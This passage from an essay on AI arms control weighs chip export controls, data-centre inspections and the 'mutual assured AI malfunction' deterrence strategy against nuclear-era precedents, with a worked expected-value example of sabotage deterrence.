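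An AI agency could make some similar checks. Inspectors could count the chips in a declared data centre and compare its electricity use with its records. The largest sites are hard to hide from satellites because they need so much power and cooling. With more access, inspectors could read logs of how much computing a company used to train a model, test the finished model for dangerous abilities, and examine how well the company guarded the model's weights.

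Inspectors could not measure how dangerous an AI model is. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this with a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the two missiles apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument can tell a permitted AI model from a banned one, and experts disagree about what the existing tests show. Fujimoto and Benz add that AI changes quickly and negotiations are slow, so a treaty could be out of date before anyone signed it.

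This is why many proposals concentrate on chips. Hendrycks and colleagues compare them to uranium, and want governments to track where they are and keep them from terrorists and hostile small states. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", which Hatz describes, would combine such restrictions with safety regulation at home and a promise to share AI's benefits. The comparison with fissile material holds in some respects and fails in others:

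| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who can make it | A few states with expensive plants | A few companies, mostly dependent on factories in Taiwan |
| Amount needed | At least several kilograms for each bomb | Falls as training methods improve |
| Needed for every copy | Yes | Far fewer to run a model than to train it |
| Peaceful uses | Mainly power and research | Much of the computing industry |
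| Useful life | Thousands of years or more | A few years |

The most important difference, in the third row, is that a thief who steals the plans for a bomb still needs plutonium, while someone who steals a model's weights can use them with a small fraction of the chips that trained it. Chip controls can therefore delay a rival's training but do little once a model has leaked. The short life of chips helps the countries imposing the controls, because a country cut off from new chips will have an outdated stock within a few years.

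Even the control of uranium had limited success. By the end of the war the United States and Britain held about 90% of the world's high-grade ore, according to Ord. The Soviet Union found uranium in defeated Germany, which saved it about a year, and tested a bomb in 1949. Lower-grade ore was too common to control for long. The gap between American and Chinese AI models has also narrowed while American chip controls have tightened. The controls have not kept the American lead from shrinking, though nobody knows how large it would be without them.

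### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states will simply agree to stop, and rely on a threat instead. Their strategy of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is meant to work as follows:

1. A state begins a project that could give it dominance through superintelligence.
2. Its rivals find out through spying.
3. They see a threat to their survival whether the project succeeds or its developers lose control of it.
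4. They sabotage it, beginning with covert interference in training and going as far as an attack on the data centres.
5. Because it expects this, the state does not try in the first place.

"Superintelligence Strategy" claims that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep this deterrence stable, the paper suggests that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

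MAIM resembles mutual assured destruction mostly in name. Nuclear deterrence relies on a threat to punish an attacker, and it has worked if nobody ever carries out the threat. Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project in peacetime, before the rival has attacked anyone, and they might have to do it again every few months. A missile launch is also fairly unmistakable, whereas a data centre training a medical model might look the same as one training a model meant to secure dominance. Finally, missile submarines can retaliate after almost any first strike, but saboteurs cannot be sure of succeeding, because the target can hide its work, copy it to another site or improve its defences.

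Sabotage alone may also fail to deter a state from racing. In the game with p = 0.05, a state that races alone expects to gain 5. Suppose that its rivals have a 70% chance of noticing in time and that their sabotage then works 60% of the time. They stop the project in 42% of cases, which reduces the expected gain to 2.9, so racing is still better than stopping. Racing would lose its advantage only if the state lost about 7 from each successful sabotage, nearly as much as from losing the race. Wrecking its data centres might inflict a loss that large, but a raid heavy enough to do so could start a war between nuclear powers, which is the kind of catastrophe that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

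As precedents for preventive action, Hendrycks and colleagues cite Bertrand Russell's proposal for nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and American plans in the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear programme. Neither attack took place, and both countries got the bomb. The sabotage of Germany's heavy water supply is a more encouraging case, but Germany was already at war with its attackers and depended on one vulnerable plant. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. These cases suggest that states sometimes sabotage a dangerous project but are much more reluctant when its owner can hit back hard, as the United States and China both can.

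Treaties and MAIM also require governments to control their own developers. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first. Truman could have stopped the American bomb programme with an order, because the government owned it. An American president who promised China today to slow AI development would need the legal power to impose that on several private companies, and the accord of September 2026 does not provide it.
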